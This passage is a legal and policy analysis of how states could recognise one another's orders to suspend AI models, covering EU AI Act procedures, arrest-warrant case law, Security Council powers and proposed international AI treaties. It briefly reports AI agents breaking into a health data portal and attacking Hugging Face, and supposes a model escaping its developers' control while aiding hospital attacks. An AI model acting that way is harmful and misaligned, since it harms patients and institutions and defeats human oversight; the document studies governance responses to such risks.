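An order from a market regulator leaves the model available in every other country. States could close part of that gap by agreeing in advance to carry out one another's orders if the issuing body meets standards they all accept. The host state's own officials would enforce each order, so the arrangement would stay within the *Lotus* limit, and no government would have to give power to a new international body.

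Mutual recognition is also faster than asking each country to decide for itself. A state that receives an order from a qualified issuer checks a short list of points and acts, without repeating the investigation. But if one regulator misjudges a model, people in every participating country may lose access to it, so most of the law on mutual recognition concerns who qualifies to issue orders and how much the receiving state may check.

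The European Union has the most developed rules on both points. Its AI Act contains a form of mutual recognition for AI systems, and courts have ruled many times under its criminal law on who may issue an order that other states must carry out.

### How a national measure spreads under the AI Act

The AI Act's procedure comes from EU product-safety law, which uses it for products such as unsafe toys. Under *Article 79*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the procedure begins when a national market surveillance authority has good reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

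1. The authority evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of at most 15 working days.
2. If the breach extends beyond its own country, the authority tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it required. The company must put things right across the whole EU market.
3. If the company doesn't do enough in time, the authority restricts, withdraws or recalls the system on its national market. It then notifies the Commission and the other states, describing the breach, the risk, the supply chain and the company's arguments.
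4. The other national authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them does, the law treats the measure as justified, and every national authority must restrict the system on its own market without undue delay.

The period for objections falls to 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans. An objection sends the dispute to the Commission, so one government can delay recognition for months but cannot veto it. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 81*, the Commission must consult the company and the authority that acted, then decide within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. If it upholds the measure, all member states must restrict the system; otherwise, the first state must lift its measure.

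Suppose a Danish company uses somebody else's model to build an app that turns photographs of people into realistic nude images, with no safeguards against using it on people who have not consented. The Digital Omnibus added such apps to the practices banned by the AI Act. If the company ignored an order to withdraw the app, the Danish authority would block it in Denmark and notify the authorities in other member states. If nobody objected within 30 days, Spain's authority would have to act against the app in Spain without proving the breach again.

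Spain would recognise the Danish finding and then take its own measure, since the Danish authority could not give orders to a Spanish app store. The Act requires only that the measure be "appropriate", so measures may differ between countries, but a Spanish company always receives its orders from a Spanish authority and can challenge them in a Spanish court.

The procedure is slow. After the first authority finishes its evaluation, a company that refuses to cooperate could keep selling an ordinary non-compliant system elsewhere in the EU for nearly four months, or nearly seven if someone objected. Other states can act sooner but don't have to. This delay may be tolerable for a biased recruitment tool, but not for a system that is helping attackers break into hospitals.

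Articles 79 and 81 also cover much less than their wording suggests. They leave out general-purpose models, which fall under Article 93. National authorities cannot use these articles against systems such as ChatGPT, which the AI Office supervises. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can send the Office a reasoned request. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives the Office up to four months to say whether it will act.

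A recital in the Act also limits the procedure to high-risk systems, banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules (Springlex, 2024). Because the main high-risk duties have been postponed, the procedure is for now mostly useful against banned practices and undisclosed AI.

These articles concern only the market, which is their most important gap when a model is dangerous. If a developer stores weights in a Finnish data centre and offers nobody in the EU a product that uses them, Articles 79 and 81 do not require Finland to disconnect the servers.

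### Which issuers the Court of Justice accepts

A scheme for disconnecting servers would need a stricter rule about who can give the order, and the European arrest warrant is the best-tested model. When one EU member state issues a warrant, another must arrest the person and hand them over, with limited exceptions. The law requires a warrant to be a "judicial decision" by a "judicial authority" but doesn't define either term, so the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has had to decide which bodies qualify.

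In November 2016 the Court of Justice of the EU held that two bodies that had issued European arrest warrants were not judicial authorities. They were Sweden's National Police Board, in *Poltorak*, and Lithuania's Ministry of Justice, in *Kovalkovas*. The Court ruled this way even though each warrant was issued to enforce a prison sentence that a court had already imposed. *Council Framework Decision 2002/584/JHA of 13 June 2002* (Council of the EU, 2016), a note from the Czech and German delegations, quotes both rulings. ECBA's *The European Arrest Warrant*, a handbook for defence lawyers, explains that police forces and ministries do not offer the guarantees on which trust between the member states' courts depends.

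In a third ruling that day, *Özçelik*, the Court accepted a national arrest warrant that Hungarian police had issued and a public prosecutor had confirmed. It treated the confirmation as a judicial decision because the prosecutor was legally independent of the government and had adopted the warrant as his own.

The Court applied the independence requirement to prosecutors in *OG and PI* in May 2019. German prosecutors in Lübeck and Zwickau had issued European arrest warrants for two men in Ireland, one of them accused of murder. The men argued that the prosecutors answered to a justice minister, who could instruct them in a particular case. The Court agreed that this disqualified them, even if a judge had issued the German arrest warrant on which the European one was based. Its press release, *German public prosecutor's offices do not provide a sufficient guarantee of independence* (Court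 of Justice of the EU, 2019), states that it must be "beyond doubt" that the decision lies with the issuing authority and not ultimately with the executive.

Nobody had to show that a minister had interfered in either case, because the legal possibility was enough. This disadvantages a country whose ministers rarely use such a power, but it makes the test practical. A judge in Dublin can quickly check whether German law allows ministers to instruct prosecutors, but could hardly investigate what a German minister said to a prosecutor in private. An official who had to decide within hours whether to honour an AI order would need such a test even more.

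On the same day, in *PF*, the Court accepted that Lithuania's Prosecutor General was sufficiently independent of the government. It left the Irish Supreme Court to decide whether people could properly challenge his decisions in court. The campaign group Fair Trials reports that the Court later approved Belgian, French and Swedish prosecutors too.

Austrian prosecutors are also open to ministerial instructions, but the Court reached a different result in *NJ* in October 2019. According to Agence Europe's *Court interprets EU law governing European arrest warrant*, Vienna's public prosecutor had issued a warrant for a man held in Germany for theft, and the Vienna Regional Court had confirmed it. The Court of Justice accepted this arrangement on the condition that, before the warrant is sent, the confirming court independently reviews whether it meets the legal conditions and is proportionate,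 with access to the whole criminal file.

These rulings concern arrest and do not govern AI, but under their tests Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would fail for the same reason as the Lithuanian ministry's warrant. An order from the Secretary of Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act would also fail, because nobody outside the executive has to approve it first. Anthropic's draft bill would satisfy even the test in *OG and PI*, because a federal judge would decide.

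### The looser test for investigation orders

The Court is less demanding when one state asks another for evidence. A European Investigation Order can require the police in another member state to search an office or obtain bank records. In case C-584/19, decided in December 2020, a Hamburg prosecutor sent one to Vienna in a fraud case. The prosecutor could not have issued an arrest warrant, because Hamburg's Senator for Justice could give him instructions. The Court still held that the arrest-warrant rule "is not applicable" to investigation orders, according to its press release, which the lawyers' association AEA-EAL (2020) reposted.

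Part of the reason is the wording of the law. According to training material from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), the directive on investigation orders expressly lists public prosecutors among the issuers, while the law on arrest warrants refers only to a judicial authority. Under the directive, other bodies can issue orders if a judge, court or prosecutor validates them. Wahl (2025), in *ECJ*, reports a further ruling from July 2025 that an administrative authority that investigates crimes could issue orders, even for measures that needed a court's authorisation under its national law.

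The Court also relied on the directive's other safeguards. The issuer must consider whether the measure is necessary and proportionate, and whether it could have ordered the same measure in a similar domestic case. The executing state can use a less intrusive measure if it achieves the same result, and can refuse if there are substantial grounds to believe that the order would violate fundamental rights. Unlike an arrest warrant, an order for bank records doesn't deprive anyone of their liberty.

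An order to suspend an AI model falls somewhere between an arrest and a request for evidence. A regulator could argue for the looser test because nobody goes to prison and a mistaken suspension can be lifted within hours, whereas a wrongly arrested person cannot get back the time in custody. But a request for evidence lets a business carry on, while a suspension can deprive thousands of people of a service they had no reason to think was at risk. The regulator's argument is persuasive for a suspension of two or three days, but much weaker once hospitals and companies have to replace the model.

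### Orders sent directly to a company abroad

Arrest warrants and investigation orders pass from one public authority to another. Two newer EU regulations let an authority send its order directly to a company in another member state, which saves time but gives the host state less chance to object before the company complies.

The *e-Evidence Regulation*, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, has applied since 18 August 2026. It allows criminal investigators to order online service providers to hand over data or preserve them. The more the data reveal about someone's private life, the more independent the issuer has to be:

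- For subscriber data, such as the name on an account, a judge, court or public prosecutor can issue the order. Another investigating authority, such as the police, needs one of them to validate it.
- For the content of messages and most data about who contacted whom, only a judge or court can issue the order. A prosecutor can no longer do so alone or validate an order from the police.
- For preserving data that investigators may request later, the rules are the same as for subscriber data.

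In an emergency, the police or another investigating authority can order a company to preserve data or hand over subscriber data before anyone validates the order. The emergency must involve an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure that people's lives or safety depend on. The authority must also have the power to do the same in a similar domestic case. It must seek validation within 48 hours. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, the authority must withdraw the order at once and delete the data or restrict their use. The police need a judge's approval before ordering a company to hand over the content of messages, even in an emergency.

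A company normally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. For the more revealing kinds of data, the issuer must usually notify an authority in the host state, which can refuse on four grounds, including a manifest breach of a fundamental right. In an emergency, the host authority has 96 hours to raise a ground for refusal. The company will probably have handed over the data by then, so a refusal might only limit how investigators can use the data.

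The *terrorist-content regulation*, Regulation (EU) 2021/784, is faster still. Since June 2022, an authority in any member state has been able to issue an order giving a website one hour to remove terrorist content or block access to it throughout the EU. Member states can give this power to an administrative body, the police or a court. The chosen body needs no judge's approval, but it may not take instructions from any other body when using this power. Unlike *Kovalkovas*, the regulation lets an administrative body issue orders and relies on that body's independence.

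The issuing authority must send a copy of a cross-border order to the authority in the company's host state, which has 72 hours to examine it. The company and the person who posted the content also have 48 hours to ask for an examination. If the host authority finds that the order seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights, the order loses its legal effect and the company must restore the content. The company can challenge the original order in the issuing state's courts and the host authority's decision in the host state's courts.

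The removal order is the closest existing parallel to an emergency AI suspension, because the company acts first and can later undo what it did. But a removal order normally affects particular posts or videos. Suspending a widely used model within an hour could cause a great deal of damage before the host state began reviewing the order.

### What an AI recognition scheme would have to settle

| Scheme | Who may issue | What the host state may check | Main time limits |
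|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 79 and 81 | National market surveillance authority | Any national authority may object; the Commission decides | 3 months to object; 6 months for a decision |
| Arrest warrant | Court or independent prosecutor; other prosecutors with a court's endorsement | A judicial authority decides whether one of the limited grounds for refusal applies | Normally 60 days from arrest to decision |
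| Investigation order | Judge, court or prosecutor; other investigators with validation | Rights and other listed grounds; may choose a milder measure | 30 days to decide, then 90 to act |
| e-Evidence order | Depends on the type of data | Four grounds, usually only for the more revealing data | 10 days; 8 hours in an emergency |
| Terrorist-content order | Any designated authority that takes no instructions | Serious or manifest violations | 1 hour to remove; 72 hours to check |

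The columns can only be judged together. A ministry might be an acceptable issuer if the host state had a month to examine the evidence, but not if a data centre had to obey within an hour. *Independence* and *validation* can also substitute for each other, as the case of the Austrian prosecutors showed. A government that wants its interior minister to handle AI emergencies could have a court confirm each of the minister's orders before sending it abroad.

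The *grounds for refusal* need more thought for AI than for arrests. An arrest mainly affects one person, so the existing grounds mostly concern that person's rights. A host state asked to suspend a model would also want to protect the hospitals, banks and power companies that rely on it. The state could reasonably claim a right to delay the order, or carry out only part of it, while they switched to an alternative. But if the exception covered ordinary commercial losses, a government could use it to protect a profitable data-centre industry.

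In a case from Belgium, the Court of Justice held that a state refusing to surrender a convicted person under a European arrest warrant must make sure the person does not go unpunished, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice stresses that non-execution of European arrest warrant* reports. But according to *A judicial authority cannot refuse to execute a European arrest warrant* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), the host state may not refuse a warrant and take over the sentence unless the issuing state consents. Without that consent, the issuing state can keep its warrant in force.

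Under a similar rule for AI, a host state that rejected a suspension order would have to propose another way to contain the danger, such as cutting the servers off from the internet while researchers studied the model. The issuing state would then decide whether the alternative was sufficient for it to withdraw its order.

Remedies matter most when an order takes effect before anyone can contest it. The EU's criminal justice agency, Eurojust (2023), summarises a ruling that a court in the issuing state must be able to review the decision to issue an arrest warrant, though not necessarily before the person is surrendered. Applied to AI, this would let a host state suspend a model immediately, but only if the developer could then challenge the order in the issuing state's courts. A developer based outside that state would need the same right as a local one, and arguably so would the data centre.

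### An illustration: suspending weights in another state

No EU law provides for the order in this hypothetical example. Suppose the member states have adopted a scheme built from the rules above. A small Portuguese developer has gone bankrupt, and its staff have lost control of its model. A copy still runs in a Finnish company's data centre, and criminals have been using it to attack hospital networks. A Portuguese safety agency wants to stop the copy running tonight.

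The agency first sends an order to the data centre and a copy to its Finnish counterpart. The order identifies the weights by a digital fingerprint calculated from the files, so that the company disconnects the right model. It summarises the evidence and requires the company to stop running the model and preserve the weights. The agency doesn't ask for deletion, because nobody could reverse it if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

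The data centre must comply within eight hours, the emergency deadline from the e-Evidence Regulation. An hour would probably be too short, because staff have to find every running copy of the model and check whether other customers' systems share the same machines.

A Portuguese judge must validate the order within 48 hours, or it lapses and the data centre reconnects the model. The judge sees the agency's full file, as the Vienna court did.

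The Finnish authority must finish checking Portugal's order for serious or manifest mistakes within 72 hours. It finds that a clinic in Tampere uses the same model to sort urgent referrals, so it proposes to keep one isolated copy running for the clinic. Finland could make that change itself under a rule like the one for investigation orders, if the narrower measure worked equally well. It would need Portugal's agreement under a rule like the one for arrest warrants.

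The order expires after seven days unless a Portuguese court renews it at a hearing where the bankrupt company's administrators, the data centre and the clinic can all speak.

The Finnish check would be the hardest step. If Portugal learned of the attacks from an intelligence service, it might refuse to send the evidence abroad, and the Finnish authority would then have to check for manifest mistakes without seeing the most important evidence. A scheme could let a few security-cleared officials from each state see such material, but it would then depend on trust between intelligence services as well as between courts.

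The independence requirement would also be a problem if Portugal's agency answered to a minister. Under *OG and PI*, the order would be invalid until the judge validated it, so the data centre could ignore it for up to two days. To avoid that delay, the member states would have to let emergency orders take effect for a short period without independent approval, as the e-Evidence Regulation does for some data.

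### States without a common court

This arrangement is plausible between Portugal and Finland because the same AI Act applies in both, the Commission can settle their disagreements, and the Court of Justice decides for both what a judicial authority is. In *OG and PI*, the Court held that the term must have the same meaning throughout the EU. Otherwise, Germany could have classed its own prosecutors as independent while Ireland classed the same prosecutors as dependent.

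Even within the EU, mutual trust between states has limits. Eurojust's *Case-law by the Court of Justice of the EU* (2021) explains that a state may not reject every arrest warrant from a country merely because the independence of that country's courts is generally in doubt. But the Court requires a judge to assess first the general problem and then whether it creates a real risk for the person concerned.

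EU states must make stricter checks when a request comes from outside the EU. In *Petruhhin*, Russia asked Latvia to extradite an Estonian. The Court of Justice held that Latvia must first inform Estonia and surrender him there if Estonia wanted to prosecute him and had jurisdiction. Latvia also had to verify that extraditing him to Russia would not violate his protection against inhuman treatment and the death penalty.

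The United Kingdom is a more encouraging comparison because it has kept a fast surrender system with the member states since leaving the EU. The system operates under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement of 2020, although the Court of Justice has no authority over British courts. A joint committee handles disputes about the system, and either side can suspend it. In *Alchaster* (2024), the Court of Justice considered British warrants for a man in Ireland who feared that new British rules on early release would increase his punishment retroactively. It held that the Irish court had to examine the risk itself, even though Britain's Supreme Court had already rejected a similar argument. Recognition can therefore survive without a common court, but the host state checks more and each order takes longer.

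The United States has accepted something similar for data. Under an agreement in force since October 2022, British authorities can send orders for communications data directly to American companies. American law requires independent review or oversight of such orders, and the US government can declare that the agreement doesn't cover a particular order. The agreement only removes the American laws that would stop a company from complying, so any obligation to comply comes from British law.

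An AI agreement on this pattern could list the approved issuers by name, cover only short suspensions and let either government withdraw. But the United States would have less reason to sign it than it had to sign the data agreement. The weights of the leading American models are in the United States, so American officials would carry out other countries' orders much more often than other countries would carry out American ones. The United States would gain more from the agreement if it feared Chinese or open-weight models running in European data centres. As long as it can threaten those data centres with chip restrictions, it may see little need for an agreement.

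States might accept one another's test results even if they won't carry out one another's orders. The US Food and Drug Administration relies on European inspections of medicine factories, after assessing each member state's inspectors separately, but still decides for itself whether to keep a medicine off the American market. Under a similar arrangement for AI, one government's laboratory could establish that a model helps people build weapons, and other governments would then decide under their own laws whether to suspend it. They would avoid repeating weeks of tests, but any of them could accept the finding and still leave the model running.

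Neither version would reach a state that stays out. A developer that expected a suspension could move its weights there in advance, and the participating states could then only block the service at home or pressure the host state in other ways. An arrest-warrant system can work despite a few safe havens because a fugitive in one has usually stopped committing crimes in the country he fled, but a model hosted in one can keep serving users in any country that doesn't block it.

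## An international body with power to issue binding orders

Nearly every country that might stay out of a recognition scheme belongs to the United Nations, whose members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Unlike any regulator, export agency or recognition scheme, the Council could therefore order a government to shut down a model without that government's consent.

The argument for such a power starts with the claim that superintelligence would threaten people everywhere if anybody built it anywhere. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, makes this claim in a talk published as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* By superintelligence he means AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. On his view, only a treaty that covers the whole world is enough.

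The problem exists even if the prediction is wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. Australians had no say in how OpenAI was supervised.

A national issuer also has a credibility problem. If the US Commerce Department told Beijing that Kimi K2.7 was dangerous and had to go offline, Chinese officials would reasonably wonder whether Commerce was protecting the public or American companies. They would find it harder to dismiss the same finding from a body whose inspectors included Chinese scientists.

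### What the Security Council could order

Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out the Council's powers over threats to peace. Suppose the model in State A, from the earlier four-state example, is helping attackers shut down hospitals in several countries, and A's government refuses to act. The other governments could take the matter to the Council, which would proceed in four steps.

1. Under Article 39, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define a threat. The Council has applied the term to terrorism and, in 2014, to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so attacks on hospitals would probably qualify. It would be harder to justify the finding for a model that could help with such attacks but hadn't yet done so.
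2. Under Article 41, the Council chooses measures short of armed force. The examples in the text include interrupting economic relations and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which describes blocking an online service quite well for 1945. The Council could order A to stop the model, order other states to block it, and ban sales of chips and cloud services to the developer.
3. At least nine of the 15 members must vote in favour. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat the resolution by voting against it, though not by abstaining.
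4. States carry out the measure under their own laws, because the Council has no officials who could enter a data centre. The American president can do this by executive order under a 1945 statute, while the EU passes a regulation.

Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in other treaties. State B could therefore disconnect its copy of the model even if a trade agreement guaranteed A's companies access to B's market. In the *Kadi* cases, however, European courts reviewed how the EU carried out such resolutions.

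The UN Security Council can issue binding orders quickly. It imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, but in that case both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to act.

The permanent members would often disagree about AI, and the veto matters more here than for most threats because the leading developers are in the United States and China. A permanent member can veto measures against itself, since the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement. The Council could therefore act against a model in Uruguay, but it could act against Fable only if the United States allowed it, and against Kimi only if China did.

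A veto can also keep a mistaken order in force. Unless a resolution has an expiry date, the Council needs a new one to end it, and a single permanent member can block that. A veto can also stop the gathering of evidence. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended the panel's investigations while the sanctions stayed in force.

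Permanent members might accept a general rule more easily. In resolution 1540 (2004), the Security Council required every state to pass laws against helping terrorists get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could similarly require every state to have an authority with the power to shut down a dangerous model. This would fill gaps in national law, but it would do little where a government was unwilling to act, because each government would still decide when to use the power.

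### Inspection by the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies

Proposals for an AI agency usually borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, or from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both send their own inspectors into member states, but neither can shut down a factory.

IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, take samples and install cameras and seals. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container but doesn't stop them from opening it. If the inspectors find a breach, the case goes to a 35-member Board of Governors, which usually decides by simple majority, with no vetoes. The Board can call on the state to correct the breach, and it can also withdraw the agency's technical help and report the state to the Security Council. The Council and its members decide whether to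 impose sanctions or use force.

This can take more than four years, as it did with Iran. An opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant there in August 2002. The Board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Much of the delay came from European governments trying to negotiate a settlement, so a faster procedure would not have removed all of it.

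The OPCW has a stronger power to inspect. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, and the 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has publicly requested one, perhaps because the request amounts to an accusation. The OPCW can suspend the rights of a member that breaks the rules, as it did with Syria in 2021. It can also refer grave cases to the UN and recommend that other states take action.

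These agencies do show that inspectors can check many sites. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and governments have declared 97 chemical weapons factories, most of them now verifiably destroyed, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Inspectors can see a factory, but a copy of a model's weights fits on a few storage drives, so an AI agency would have to count chips instead.

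### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty built around such counting. It would ban the largest training runs worldwide until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would set policy. A Coalition Technical Body of inspectors and other specialists would run the system under a Director-General.

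The treatment of a training run would depend on the number of computing operations it used:

- Below 10^22 operations, the developer would need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the host state would have to report the run in advance and give the Technical Body supervised access to the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
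- Above 10^24, the treaty would ban the run unless the Technical Body made an exception, for example for medical technology.

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and would have covered DeepSeek-V3, whose training used about 3 × 10^24 operations. Further training of models that existed before the treaty could use at most 10^23 operations.

Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspectors. BIS's November rule starts at 758 H100s. The treaty's limit is so low because 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A cluster just under the limit would need roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations.

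The treaty's nearest equivalent to a restriction order is a pause, which the Technical Body can order for one training run or a whole class of runs if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the Body considers the runs safe. The host state would have to make the developer comply.

But either member of the Executive Council could veto the Technical Body's order to pause. Either government could therefore stop a training run before it began, by having its inspector withhold approval, but could also use its veto to keep a run going once it had started. If a Chinese model became alarming halfway through training, for example, Beijing could veto the pause and let training finish.

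The United States would then have to rely on what the treaty calls *Protective Actions*. Scher and colleagues envisage diplomacy and economic sanctions first, then other means of disrupting the project, which could include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A dispute procedure is supposed to make such actions rarer, but neither of the treaty's two organs is a court, so the two strongest parties could end up judging their own dispute.

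The inspection rules are also weaker than the OPCW's in one respect. The proposed body's Executive Council would approve challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If that rule applies to inspections, the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it.

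| Body | Who finds the facts | Strongest decision | How it votes | Who carries it out | Who judges disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Member states and expert panels | Binding order to all UN members | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | States | No court with general power to annul its decisions |
| IAEA | Its inspectors | Finding of a breach and referral to the UN | Usually a simple majority of the Board | States | Arbitrators, for some disputes |
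| OPCW | Its inspectors | Suspension of a member's rights and referral to the UN | Two-thirds, if members can't reach consensus | States | International Court of Justice, if both sides agree |
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Pause in training | Technical Body decides; either Executive Council member can veto | Host state, with pressure from others | Treaty procedure without a court |

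The treaty would not have given anyone power to withdraw Fable, because it restricts training and leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues accepted in 2025 that once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments must also control how people run it, which would take more intrusive measures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following summer ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, so a treaty signed now would probably also need controls on running existing models.

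### Plans with a tribunal, a joint laboratory or certificates for states

ControlAI, a London campaign group, published another plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. The plan begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. National regulators would license developers and shut down forbidden projects. In a later phase, an international commission would set and monitor common limits, and an International AI Tribunal would hear disputes.

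A tribunal would let someone other than the accuser judge an accused government's case. That is an improvement on leaving the matter to the United States and China, but it depends on how states choose the judges. The World Trade Organization had a respected appeals body until the United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. An AI tribunal could be disabled in the same way if appointments required every government's consent.

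The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, another proposal, divides the work among more bodies. A council would make political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor whether states followed them, and a separate mechanism would settle disputes. Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run AI in the second-highest risk category, and nobody could develop AI in the highest category until it was safe enough.

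If an international laboratory ran the model on its own servers, its staff could carry out an order to switch the model off themselves. The servers would still be in some country, though, and that country's police could keep the staff out.

Robert Trager and eleven co-authors suggested a less centralised system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify states instead of companies or models. Its assessors would check whether a country's laws and regulators met international standards. Other states would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI had been used to make them, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

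Suppose State C's regulator lets companies release models without testing them. The organisation would withdraw C's certificate, and the other states would stop the trade at their own borders. C's regulator would still be the only authority giving orders to C's companies. International aviation works partly this way. UN assessors audit national regulators, and other countries can restrict airlines from states that supervise them badly.

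The organisation's voting rules would matter a great deal. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the precedents for the plan, puts countries on its money-laundering blacklist by consensus, so friendly governments can protect a country that belongs on it. Certification also works slowly. Withdrawing C's certificate would not stop a model that was already attacking hospitals, although the threat of withdrawal might have made C appoint a competent regulator years earlier.

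Trager's plan works only if a country that fails the assessment fears losing the trade. That is plausible for C, but few governments could afford to refuse every American or Chinese product made with the help of AI. The plan therefore avoids a formal veto but leaves the great powers their advantage. It may still be influential because, according to Uuk, one of its co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the AI Act's panel of independent scientists.

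### Would the great powers accept it?

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development, and that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty. But they argue that leaders would agree to it if they understood the danger, and that governments could start with less demanding steps such as sharing information. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

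That is surely true, but governments disagree about whether the next model could do so. A government that thinks the chance is tiny may prefer the military and economic advantage. The events of 2026 give each side some support. Attacks by AI agents made both governments more worried, and they started talking, but neither has accepted a limit on training.

The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that great powers are more willing to restrict others than themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to open to IAEA inspectors, but requires all other members to accept full inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues believe that a ban on superintelligence could not allow even one such exception. They would deny AI chips to countries outside their proposed treaty,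 which is more credible if the United States and China enforce the ban together.

To avoid slow decisions, the proposed treaty would let the Director-General immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the limits on research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is a sensible emergency rule, and the pause order could work just as quickly if neither government objected. However, the treaty's speed depends on having few decision-makers, which makes it less representative.

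India and Brazil, for example, could join the treaty and would then have to obey it, but they would get no vote unless the existing members of the Executive Council admitted them. The Council could still invite them to its debates. An issuer answerable to two states is better than an issuer answerable to a single state, but it falls short of the original argument, which was that everybody bears the risk.

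Critics also worry that companies would capture the body. Scher and colleagues estimate that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. An agency would have to recruit inspectors from that small group, many of whom have worked, or hope to work, for the companies they would inspect. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a similar concern when Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Washington to relax competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes his warning that a few Silicon Valley companies could "pull up the ladder behind them".

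*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty that would take effect only if AI came close to escaping human control. It would have national AI safety institutes judge how close is too close. Because the institutes are public bodies, they are independent of the developers, which are mostly private. But an institute that needs a company's permission to test a model still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Compulsory access, which the European Commission already has, would protect an institute's independence better.

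Governments could capture the body too. Executive Council members would fund the Technical Body, appoint its Director-General for four years and could recall that person. Both governments would have to agree to a recall, so neither could remove a Director-General alone. The Director-General would therefore be harder to remove than Commerce Secretary Lutnick was when he sent his letter to Anthropic, because the President could have fired Lutnick at any time.

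The hardest objection is that enforcement could concentrate power. To enforce their treaty, Scher and colleagues would have governments gather the world's AI chips into monitored buildings, restrict some research and interview researchers. They admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit abuse by keeping the powers narrow and open to scrutiny and sharing control among several countries.

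Whether that reply is convincing depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within a few years may accept a great deal of surveillance to prevent it. A skeptic sees a permanent inspection system run by two governments, with no court where a wrongly accused researcher could appeal, but might still support a narrower treaty that allowed inspectors to stop a particular model after an attack.

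### Diplomacy in late 2026

None of the talks under way by early December 2026 would give an international body power to order a model taken offline. The most serious talks are between the United States and China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

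Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when an incident was serious enough to tell the other side. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. If the channel works, each government could ask the other to stop a model, but the other could refuse.

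Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Shared tests could eventually ease the credibility problem, since Beijing would find it harder to reject a result from a method it had helped to choose.

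Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, when they would take effect or how the two countries would apply them. Trump's two statements are compatible if he is willing to make a deal with Beijing but not to accept rules from a larger group.

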